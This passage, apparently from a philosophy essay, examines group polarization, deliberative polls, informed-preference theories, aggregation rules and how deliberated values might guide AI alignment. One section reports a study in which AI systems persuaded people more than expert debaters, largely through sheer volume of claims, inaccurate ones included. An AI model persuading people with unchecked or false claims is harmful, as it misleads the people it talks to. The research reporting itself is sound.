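Neblo's groups did not become more extreme, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that deliberating groups usually do. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he called it "a striking empirical regularity" that discussion moves a group and its members towards a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.

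Conformity is one cause. The other is a one-sided supply of arguments, which can affect even people who feel no social pressure. Suppose five neighbours all lean towards the tram. Each knows two arguments for it that none of the others know, and all five know the same single argument against it, the cost. After they share what they know, each has ten arguments for the tram, eight of them new, and still only one against. The new arguments may all be sound, and each neighbour will probably be more confident than before. But if they had all leaned against the tram and brought different objections, they would have learned just as much on the other side.

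Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The discussions mainly made people's views more extreme. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

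The experiment is small, but it shows why agreement between separate groups can mislead. If only the Boulder groups had met, an observer would have seen several independent groups all become more liberal, and might have concluded that the liberal side had the better arguments. But the Colorado Springs groups discussed the same issues and moved the other way. The direction of each city's shift reflects where its people started and is not evidence about global warming, since at most one city can have moved closer to the truth.

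### Whether deliberative polls avoid the problem

Deliberative polls try to prevent these effects, and Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether they succeed. The team includes Fishkin, so the people who designed the method were testing it. They used 21 polls, in which 5,736 people had discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. Counting each issue that each group discussed separately gave them 2,601 cases. They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three patterns:

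- homogenization = spread of the group's opinions before − spread afterwards
- polarization = how far the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale
- domination = how far the group's average moved towards the view that its advantaged members held at the start

They measured spread by the standard deviation and counted men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged. A negative figure means the opposite happened. For example, a group that moves from 0.6 to 0.55 has a polarization of −0.05, because it moved away from 1, the nearer end.

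| Pattern | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. The groups became slightly more alike, but they moved away from the nearer extreme a little more often than towards it. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other. Individual opinions moved by an average of 0.2 on the scale, so the results are not small simply because nobody changed their mind.

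Luskin and colleagues reason that if social pressure were driving opinion, all three patterns would appear much more than half the time, whereas people who weigh the arguments should produce each pattern in roughly half the cases. The first claim is persuasive, and the results are strong evidence against the idea that discussion always pushes groups to extremes. But finding each pattern about half the time is weaker evidence of weighing arguments than it may seem, because Rosa's random ticks would produce the same result, and a slanted briefing might too. If every briefing exaggerated the benefits of public spending, groups that already favoured a spending proposal would become more extreme, while groups that opposed one would become more moderate. With equal numbers of each group in the polls, the average polarization could be close to zero even though the briefings had misled everybody.

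Luskin and colleagues define a distortion as a move away from what a person would think with unlimited information and reflection. They acknowledge that nobody can observe that ideal view. Their study can therefore rule out three common signs of distortion, but it cannot measure how close participants came to that ideal view.

They attribute the difference from other studies to the precautions that deliberative polls take. Participants answer confidentially and take no group vote, which reduces the pressure to conform, while mixed tables and balanced materials supply arguments that a group might otherwise lack. Sunstein (2000) largely accepts this explanation. He wrote that Fishkin's groups do not polarize, at least not systematically, and credited the distinctive setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue.

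Some of these precautions probably matter more than others. Secret answers are not enough on their own. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that after liberals and conservatives held discussions in separate groups, even their anonymous statements of opinion had become more extreme and more alike. We would expect this from a one-sided supply of arguments, since a person convinced by her neighbours will write the same answer in private. Neblo's groups had no moderator and had to reach a decision, two conditions that should encourage conformity, yet they did not polarize. Like the deliberative polls, they brought liberals and conservatives together. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they suggest that much of the protection against polarization comes from mixing people with different views.

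Mixing people does not make them equal, and the political scientist Lupia contends that deliberation can increase imbalances of power even when the procedure looks equal, and that this limits how far it can make a decision legitimate. The near-zero figures for domination by men and by people with more education or money are some evidence against the claim that deliberation generally increases such imbalances. But they do not cover race, and Neblo found unequal influence by race in the tax discussions. They are also averages over many groups, so some residents may still have been ignored at their own tables.

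### When an AI system does the persuading

An AI system could talk to every resident of a town at once, while the barrister can sit at only one table. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, spent about 15 minutes in a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a human or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

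The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 humans in the first two experiments, and none was more persuasive than the AI average.

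Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This is only a correlation over 13 groups of conversations, but together with the effect of the restriction, it suggests that people respond to the amount of information they receive, whether or not it is true.

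People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Someone who felt she had learned a lot from false claims would presumably endorse her change of mind, which is a reason to distrust endorsement as a test of whether a view is better founded. A test of knowledge therefore has to use questions with correct answers rather than rely on people's own sense of what they learned.

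Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later, the effect among them of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Judged by durability alone, the AI systems did slightly better than the humans, although accuracy had made little difference to how persuasive anyone was. As in Dallas, the follow-up does not show whether people forgot sound arguments or recognized the flaws in weak ones.

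Persuasive power can make agreement weaker evidence, as the ratio from the tram example shows. A modestly persuasive speaker might convince 60 per cent of her listeners when she is right and 30 per cent when she is wrong. The ratio is two, so an observer who started at even odds and hears that a listener agreed with her should put the chance that she is right at two in three. A far more persuasive speaker might convince 95 per cent when he is right and 90 per cent when he is wrong. The ratio is then barely above one, and the same observer should move only from 50 to 51 per cent, because nearly everyone agrees with him whether he is right or wrong.

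A listener's agreement loses its value as evidence when a speaker can win it for false conclusions almost as easily as for true ones. Persuasiveness alone does not have this effect. Suppose a speaker convinced 95 per cent of listeners when she was right but only 30 per cent when she was wrong. An observer who started at even odds should become 76 per cent confident that she was right on hearing that a listener agreed with her. The finding that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones suggests that the AI systems in these experiments were less like her than like a speaker who is almost as persuasive when wrong as when right. But the experiments cannot show how much more often a system persuades people when it is right than when it is wrong, because every persuader argued for the position and none against it. Researchers could come closer by telling the same system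 to argue for the tram with half the residents, chosen at random, and against it with the rest. If most people in each half ended up agreeing with the system, their agreement would show only which side it had been told to take.

The same reasoning applies to systems that don't argue for a side, such as the Habermas Machine. As such a system gets better at winning endorsement for whatever it writes, an endorsement becomes weaker evidence that the statement is right.

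These results come from paid participants who typed to strangers, and people may resist persuasion more face to face or when they already trust someone else on the subject. Persuasion by AI could also leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

An organizer using AI systems in a discussion could have two equally capable ones argue opposite sides, so that their skill would roughly cancel out, or could limit them to human speed. Somebody would still have to check their claims, since a system that invented facts could always produce more arguments than one that kept to the truth. The choice of supplier also matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company that builds the systems can influence the outcome by deciding which positions its models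 will argue for, even when both sides have equal access.

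## Choosing the conditions is a value judgment

The tests that separate Lena's change of mind from Marek's rest on the assumption that a route map is a good influence on a person's view and the wish to fit in is a bad one. Hardly anyone would object, but this is a judgment about how people ought to form their views, and survey results could not establish it. The rest of C depends on similar judgments. Whoever organizes a discussion has to decide who takes part, what they read, how long each of them may speak and how their answers are turned into a result. If these decisions rest on values, the argument from preference to value needs value judgments both to support the bridge premise and to specify C.

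One way to avoid choosing the conditions would be to require all the information there is. Luskin and colleagues did something like this when they defined a distortion as a move away from what a person would think with unlimited information and reflection. This standard may not pick out a single view, even though it seems neutral.

### Which fully informed self

Rosati describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could survey all her possible lives and know how each would feel to the person living it. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two arguments against theories built on this ideal in a review of her paper.

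One argument is that a person's informed self may not share her concerns. Suppose Petra has little empathy and freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand her options fully, her informed self must grasp the discomfort she causes, which takes more empathy than Petra has. It may then want her to keep quiet. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, but Petra may care no more about what an empathetic version of herself wants than someone who hates chocolate cares about what an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants.

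Rosati also argues that nobody could occupy the bird's-eye view. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer one. Murphy quotes a related point from Sobel, that the limits these theories remove help shape how people can value things at all. For example, a woman who knew in advance how each of her friendships would end might not be able to have friends as she does now.

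Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Norlin also argues that whether people would care about the adviser's wishes is an empirical question, and suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing, a version Rosati might accept. Rosati complains that these theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that those motivations include her personal ideals. If Petra already wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to the adviser.

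These replies may save the theories, but each depends on a choice of conditions. "Everything there is to know" and "everything Petra could know" can lead to different verdicts, and so can including or excluding her ideals. The concept of being informed doesn't determine which version to use.

The differences grow with the amount of information. No human brain could hold every fact, so a fully informed self would need a mind vastly larger than a human one. Suppose Petra could meet the being she would become if her mind were expanded that far. It wants her to cover the valley with slowly turning glass machines, but it cannot explain their appeal in terms she could follow. By definition, she would agree if she went through the same expansion. The being may have discovered something precious, or it may have gone wrong during the expansion and now have little to do with her. More information cannot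 settle which is true, because the being already has all of it.

A much smaller change raises the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments, but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her informed self has read the novel, her informed preferences are selfish, but if it has not, there is something it does not know. Before reading the novel, she would call its effect brainwashing, but afterward she would say it had helped her see the truth.

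She could not exclude the novel by ruling out influences that would work whatever their content, such as an orator who could talk people into anything, because the novel works through its content. The rule would also exclude too much. People often love their home town because they grew up there, and would have loved another town just as much, yet few of them regard the attachment as a mistake. The order of reading may also matter. Two versions of the altruist could each read every book in the library, one starting with the egoist novel and the other with a nurse's memoirs, and end up with different values despite knowing the same things.

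### Where the procedure could come from

To say which informed self counts, a theorist could look for a procedure that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. If she finds none, she could use the person's actual attitudes toward procedures, or the attitudes the person would have under better conditions.

Information is the condition most likely to need no support from anyone's attitudes, because it prevents mistakes about means. But it does not settle where Femi should break his circle of preferences or which of her three convictions Greta should give up. Theorists therefore add conditions such as calm, empathy, vivid imagination or a proper balance between principles and intuitions about cases, and each needs a justification. Calm is not obviously better than anger, since an angry tenant may notice an injustice that a calmer one would let pass.

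A realist can say that the best conditions are those that make people most reliable about value, though she has no list of right answers to test them against. As Enoch pointed out, a theorist who thinks that responses under C make things valuable cannot appeal to reliability at all. She might borrow methods of reasoning that have worked in physics, where people can check the answers. But if simple theories succeed in physics because the physical world is simple, their success is no reason to prefer simple theories of what matters.

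The theorist could instead rely on the person's actual attitudes, and choose calm reflection for Petra because she trusts it. This respects Petra, but it helps only if she has a settled view about which procedure to trust. She may trust calm reflection about money and her first impressions about people, and have no view about which should prevail when she is deciding whether to lend money to a friend. The theorist can't resolve this by telling her to use whichever procedure she trusts most, because she has no view about which one that is in this case.

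It is also unclear why a person's views about procedures should overrule their other views. Hugo wants his colleague to fail and wishes he did not want it. Both are desires, so the theorist needs a reason to let the second defeat the first. People do not always give procedures priority. If Petra learned that her favourite method of reflection would leave her indifferent to her children, she would probably reject the method.

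Most people would say that actual attitudes can also be mistaken. A member of a sect might sincerely want all his beliefs to come from its leader. If his current attitudes determine the procedure, he cannot be wrong about it, however little he knows about the leader.

A natural reply is that he would not trust the leader if he knew more. This appeals to the attitudes he would have under better conditions, so the theorist has to say which conditions those are. If she answers "the ones he would choose under better conditions", she faces the same question again. She can stop the regress by requiring that a person who had been through a procedure would choose it again. But that requirement is far too easy to satisfy. The altruist who reads the egoist novel will be glad that she read it, and victims of an efficient form of brainwashing would be just as grateful for it.

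Adding further checks doesn't give the theorist a natural place to stop. Suppose she settles for what Petra would want after ten years of reflection. Petra might have seen a mistake in the eleventh year. A panel of friends might have caught one in the third year, and a second panel might have found fault with the first panel's judgment.

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe meets the same problem in a theory based on Adam Smith. On this theory, an act is morally appropriate if an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who knows the facts and has no personal stake, would approve of it. To find out whether the spectator sets the right standard, we could ask whether he would approve of his own pattern of approval. He trivially would, because for Smith approval means recognizing that someone else's feelings match one's own. If we appoint a second spectator to judge the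 first, the test is no longer trivial, but we have to explain why one spectator should judge actions and another should judge standards.

Ben-Moshe proposes to judge the spectator by a standard of accessibility, under which ordinary people must be able to recognize in him the best version of themselves. This standard favours a modest spectator over the all-knowing observer of Roderick Firth, an American philosopher who wrote in 1952 that any plausible description of an ideal observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe offers three replies to the question of what justifies accessibility. First, the standard only has to reassure people that they may rely on the spectator, since it does not determine which acts are right. Second, a person who wholeheartedly identifies with her ideal self has in effect answered the further questions too. Third, any higher standard would be unintelligible to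 human beings or would mean nothing to them.

The last reply explains why people stop at some point, but not why they should stop at this one. Different people can also recognize their best selves in different observers, since a soldier may admire courage most and a nurse compassion. Ben-Moshe responds by letting some virtues vary between societies while requiring everyone to consider the interests and perspectives of all concerned. That requirement is attractive and excludes slavery and genocide, but it is a moral commitment that someone who cares only about his own nation would reject.

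### Obeying an informed self

A person can accept a procedure and still misunderstand how to use it. Suppose Nora believes that moving abroad is good for her if and only if she would judge it good with full information, and she now has full information. When she asks whether moving is good for her, her theory makes the answer depend on her judgment, but she is asking in order to form that judgment. She can keep reasoning in a circle until she stops wondering what she would conclude and thinks about the job, the city and the friends she would leave behind.

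If Nora's theory referred to desires instead of judgments, she might escape the circle, because she could find that she wanted to go. When her desires conflict, though, there may be no answer to find, and she will have to make up her mind. She can also refuse to follow her informed self. If someone proved to her that ideal reflection would make her cruel, she would learn something about her psychology but would still have to decide how to respond. Most people would presumably try to prevent that change.

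This passivity matters less to a realist, who expects informed people to look at the reasons for and against moving. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an informed self's verdict helps make something good for a person, because if Nora may overrule that verdict, it does not by itself settle what is good for her. She can still treat her possible informed selves as advisers and trust some more than others, but then how much their advice counts depends partly on a choice she makes now.

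A group can reason in the same circular way. Suppose a moderator asks 200 residents to vote for whatever a well-informed panel would recommend about burglary, and the residents are themselves that panel. If each of them tries to predict what the others will conclude, none of them is thinking about burglary itself.

### The values behind real procedures

Organizers of real discussions cannot give anyone full information, so they choose conditions they can provide. Each usual choice has a good reason behind it, but so does at least one alternative to it.

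| Condition | Value it serves | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of voters | Every voter counts equally | Extra places for the people most affected |
| One briefing for everybody | Accuracy and a common basis for discussion | Participants choose their own questions and witnesses |
| Equal space for opposing sides | Impartiality | Space in proportion to the evidence |
| Equal speaking time | Equal standing | More time for people who need it to be understood |
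| Secret answers | Freedom from pressure | Signed answers with reasons, so that people are accountable |
| Aim of consensus | Decisions that everyone can accept | A vote, with a record of the disagreement |

The choice of sample can decide the result. Suppose a town has 50,000 adults, 500 of whom live on the street where the tram would run. A random sample of 200 will include about two of them. An organizer who thinks people should have more say over what affects them most might reserve 40 places for the street, which would make each of its residents about 25 times as likely as other people to get a place. If 55 per cent of the town supports the tram but only 20 per cent of the street does, the random sample will probably favour the tram. The sample with reserved places, where expected support is about 48 per cent, will probably reject it. An experiment with both samples would show the organizer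 how much the choice matters, but not which sample to use.

A briefing improves accuracy only on the questions its writers thought to ask. If participants had been able to call their own witnesses, someone might have asked about the bus routes missing from Vera's briefing, but they might also have spent the morning on a rumour. An organizer who values accuracy most will want experts to choose the material, while one who thinks citizens should set their own agenda will accept some wasted time.

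Organizers who want a balanced briefing have to decide which views to include, and there are several ways to do this. If 95 engineers in 100 think a tunnel is safe, a briefing that gives each side one page treats the two camps impartially but misleads readers about the evidence. Fishkin and Luskin want participants to hear every view that a significant part of the population holds. This rule protects large minorities, but it defines balance by the opinions people already have. In a slaveholding society where hardly anyone favoured abolition, organizers could have followed it and left abolition out. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from one who can judge the standards themselves, and a briefing that follows this rule comes closer to the first. But if organizers also include views that almost nobody holds, they have to decide which ones deserve a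 hearing.

Choosing equal speaking time is a value judgment because it gives everyone the same number of minutes, but not necessarily the same chance to explain themselves. If ten residents share an hour equally, each has six minutes, and one who speaks through an interpreter can say about half as much as the others. Giving her twelve minutes would give her the same chance to explain herself and leave the other nine with a little over five minutes each.

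Secret answers would have protected Marek from his neighbours' disapproval if he had not already given in to it. They also protect a resident who votes to close a hostel because he dislikes the people living there, but would be ashamed to say so. Secrecy would likewise protect legislators, who generally vote in public so that the people they represent can hold them to account. Before they print the questionnaire, the organizers of a deliberative poll have to decide whether a participant's role is more like a voter's or a legislator's.

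Fishkin and Cohen disagree about whether participants should aim for consensus. Seeking consensus protects minorities from a majority that would otherwise ignore them. It also gives anyone who prefers the status quo a kind of veto, because the status quo continues until the group agrees to change it.

Two options for each of these six conditions already give 64 possible procedures. Some are clearly worse than others, but a reasonable organizer could defend many of them.

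### Three statements and three winners

Even if everyone agreed about the sample, the briefing and the discussion, the organizers would still have to turn individual answers into a result. Suppose five people rate three possible group statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
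| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| Statement B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Statement C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |

A has the highest total rating. B has the highest minimum rating, since nobody gives it less than 4. C wins if the group compares the statements two at a time, beating A and B by three votes to two, because persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to both. All five people have given their true opinions, and which statement wins depends entirely on the rule used to combine them.

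Each rule also reflects a view about fairness. A defender of totals can say that everyone's agreement counts equally, and that A satisfies four people very well, though it leaves one dissatisfied. A defender of the best worst rating can say that a group should not issue a statement on behalf of someone who rejects it. A defender of majority comparison can say that ratings are unreliable, since one person's 6 may reflect the same enthusiasm as another's 4, so it is safer to count who prefers what. Totals also reward exaggeration. If person 1 rated A at 2 instead of her true 6, A's total would fall to 22 and C, her favourite, would win.

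Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had to choose such a rule for a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Like its successor, their system wrote candidate statements and predicted how strongly each member would agree with them, but it selected a winner with a formula that can move gradually from totals to the best worst rating:

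W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement, and α, which is zero or greater, sets how much inequality between members matters. When α is zero, W is the ordinary average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. When α is 1, the formula becomes the product of the n members' scores, raised to the power 1/n. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest counts. They call this limit Rawlsian, after the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible.

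Under this formula, A wins for α up to about 2.5, B wins above that, and C never wins. Bakker and colleagues cite a result that any rule for combining comparable scores belongs to this family if it satisfies six conditions they describe as desirable. Someone who accepts those conditions still has to choose α, and anyone who doubts that people's scores are comparable will not use the family. The Habermas Machine later switched to rankings, a change that would help C.

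Bakker and colleagues used the average in their main tests because it was easy to interpret. They also tested other rules in an experiment and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating, so the conflict in the table may be uncommon in practice. One possible explanation is that all the candidates came from one model that had learned to write agreeable statements, and a statement most members like may be one nobody hates. The predictions may also have been too rough for the rules to pick different winners consistently. In either case, the experiment cannot show that the rules are equally fair. The choice of rule could matter much more where the candidates are sharply opposed, such as three different routes for a tram.

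When Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of the system's input, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement.

### Taking information away

Most of the conditions in C add to what people know, but Rawls proposed one that takes knowledge away. In his thought experiment, people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own social position, race, gender, wealth or abilities. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* connects his idea with psychological research on deliberate ignorance, in which people choose not to know something. The veil conflicts with full information, because fully informed people would know all of these facts about themselves. An organizer choosing between the two has to decide whether she wants people to know everything relevant to their own interests or to judge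 without favouring those interests.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what difference this makes. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees for money, and some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow. It would either help the players who started with the least or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who started with the most. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose after.

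Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6 and 2.2. The effect also appeared in two smaller studies but was not detectable in a fifth, which presented the principles only as "Principle A" and "Principle B" with a chart of the outcomes. Even there, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the others when explaining their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may be less likely to affect people's choices when the principles are not described in words. If so, whoever sets the conditions must also choose how to word the options.

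They also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the game, they assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle the participant would choose for another round. The useful comparison is among people who would now lose by repeating their first choice. In one of the large studies, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off repeated that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it without the veil. Among those who had first chosen the biggest harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent, so the veil did not make every choice more stable.

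Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and these mentions predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the veil merely makes people cautious for their own sake. But Harsanyi had predicted that people behind a veil would choose whatever maximized the overall return, and some participants did. Even people who accept the veil have to decide what to do when those behind it disagree. The participants also had only two principles to choose from, and a mixed principle that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximized the total might have attracted both groups.

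The results make line 1 of the argument more precise for this game by showing what people choose with and without knowledge of their position, but they cannot show which choice has more normative weight. A participant who knows she has a poor field and wants help is not confused. Someone who thinks principles should be impartial will still discount her choice, and will admire the 66 per cent who repeated theirs even though it left them worse off. Another person, who thinks that people are entitled to look after their own interests and that a fair vote will balance them, may see no reason to hide her position from her. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the question is normative, so empirical evidence can inform the answer but not conclusively settle it.

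### How far the choice can be defended

If every choice of conditions depends on values, a sceptic may conclude that organizers can produce whatever result they like and call it a considered judgment. Defenders of informed deliberation have several replies of varying strength.

Some conditions have support from almost every side. A realist objects to a false briefing because it makes people worse judges of what is good. A subjectivist objects because people are responding to an option that does not exist, and a defender of fair procedures objects because the writer is manipulating the readers. An organizer can therefore forbid invented figures without deciding which of these views is right. That rule is enough to discount Sam's change of mind if the barrister made up his evidence.

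Not quite everyone agrees, even about deception. Some patients would rather not know that they have an incurable illness. Weidinger and colleagues told most of their participants that the other three players were human, when they were bots, and explained this only afterwards. In a study of 253 people who knew they were playing with bots, the veil still changed the choice of principle, but the researchers detected no effect on whether people stood by their choice. The larger limitation is that agreement on some conditions leaves much undecided. Almost everybody wants the briefing to be true, but the organizer still has to decide how many places to reserve for the street.

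People who disagree about the conditions can check whether their disagreement affects the outcome. Suppose the group of five considers a fourth statement, D, rated 7, 7, 6, 5 and 5. D has the highest total, 30, and the highest minimum rating, 5. It beats each of the other statements in a majority comparison, though only by two votes to one against C, because persons 1 and 2 like C and D equally. The group can adopt D without agreeing about fairness. Similarly, the altruist may not know which of her possible informed selves to trust, but if none of them would spend her savings on lottery tickets, she can rule that out.

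An organizer could apply this to the tram by running eight versions of the discussion, one for each combination of the two samples, two briefings, and secret or signed answers. If the tram wins in all eight, nobody can blame the result on one of those three choices. If it wins in six, a person who thinks each version is equally likely to be the right one would put the chance that the right version favours the tram at 75 per cent. Someone who is sure that the affected street deserves extra places will look only at the four versions that include those places.

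But robustness depends on the range of versions, and somebody has to decide which are reasonable enough to include. An organizer who wanted the tram could run seven slightly different versions of the favourable briefing and one of the other. Even versions chosen honestly may share a fault, just as 101 voters who copy one newspaper share its mistakes. If all eight versions leave out the people who will live in the town in fifty years, the tram could win in every version for the same bad reason. And on many questions the versions will disagree, most likely on those where people most want guidance.

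Another reply is that people can improve their conditions in small steps, approving each one before they take the next, without leaping to a perfect standpoint. Ben-Moshe describes how this might begin in childhood. A boy whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made will eventually find the praise unsatisfying, because she has the facts wrong. Later he may want the opinion of someone who lacks his mother's personal stake. He has then come to prefer informed and impartial judges without anyone teaching him a theory of ideal conditions. Residents could similarly start by correcting the errors in a briefing, then notice that nobody from the affected street is in the room and invite some of its residents, and then decide with them whether to change the speaking rules.

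Stepwise endorsement gives people a reason of their own to accept each improvement, which they lack when a vastly expanded mind tells them to build glass machines. It also works well for the first few steps, because most people who are tired, rushed or misinformed would like to be less so. But a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere unacceptable. The altruist could read the egoist novel one chapter at a time, and after each chapter the person she had become might be happy to continue. If there were an independent 95 per cent chance that her original self would accept each of twenty steps on reflection, the chance that she would accept them all would be about 36 per cent. She could reduce this risk by comparing each new position with her original one as well as the last, but this would protect all her existing values, including any mistaken ones. In a group, early steps can also change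 who has power over later ones. If the residents had changed the speaking rules before inviting the people from the affected street, those people would have had to argue under rules that others had written.

The sceptic's conclusion also doesn't follow, because a judgment can depend on values and still be supported by good reasons. "A court should not sell its verdicts" is a value judgment, and nobody thinks that makes it arbitrary. An organizer who gives the speaker with an interpreter twelve minutes can explain that people deserve an equal chance to be understood, and can answer objections. She can act on this reason without a further procedure to certify it. If every reason needed such certification, nobody could justify anything, including the sceptic's standards of proof.

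But if organizers can justify a value such as equal standing without holding a deliberative poll about it, they may also be able to justify a view about prison sentences directly, in which case the poll seems unnecessary. A defender can answer that people are often more confident about how to hold a discussion than about the question being discussed. The mother of a boy on probation and the shopkeeper disagree about sentences, but both may accept that each should hear the other. The procedure then lets them use the values they share to make progress on their disagreement about sentences.

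If a discussion that met every condition on the organizers' list concluded that the town should enslave its prisoners, nearly everyone would be surer that slavery is wrong than that the list was right, and would look for what was missing from the list. People can therefore use conclusions to test conditions, as well as the reverse. But an organizer who does this only when she dislikes the result will end up with a procedure that returns her own opinions. Before the discussion starts, she can guard against this by publishing her conditions, her reasons for them, and the results that would make her reconsider them.

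## Using deliberated views to decide what AI systems should value

Companies that build AI systems face the organizer's problem on a much larger scale. A chatbot answers questions about prisons, vaccines and marriages, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that model scores highly.

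When raters pick between two AI answers, their picks are raw preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a pick does not record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public. A rater who chooses the warmer of two answers about a divorce may believe that kindness matters more than candour, or may have only skimmed both. Training then combines everyone's picks into a single score.

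Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied a richer source, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. By truthfulness, some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant unpopular views. But these were raw preferences too. The median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, and nobody asked the people who wanted expert opinion what the system should do when experts disagree.

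### Gabriel's argument for a fair process

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives an influential argument for looking beyond such preferences. He considers six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, or values. He faults revealed preferences because people want things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and may have learned to want little if they have had few opportunities. Informed preferences avoid many errors of fact and reasoning, but someone with full information can still want to hurt herself or others. Interests are not enough either, since stealing may be in a person's interest even though she is not entitled to do it.

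Gabriel therefore favours values, but he observes that a system can follow only people's beliefs about value. One reason to follow these beliefs is that they may be evidence of what is really valuable. Another is that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, whether or not the beliefs are true.

Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI systems. He does not want developers to search for the true moral theory and install it. Even someone who found that theory could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reason, and building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He discusses three ways to choose principles. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, as he thinks many do about human rights. They might choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. Or they might combine their views by a formal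 rule, or by discussion and voting. He thinks democratic approval can make principles binding in a way that a good argument for them cannot.

The argument's bridge premise is that people are free and equal, so nobody should simply impose values on the rest. That is a good reason to give the result of a fair process procedural weight, but it does not show that the result is right. Gabriel notes that earlier societies accepted serious injustices and that ours may be doing the same, and he concludes that "it would be a mistake to tether AI too closely" to present morality. Even a fair process that included everyone alive could endorse an error they all share. Gabriel says that a good process should be able to cope with this possibility, but he does not explain how.

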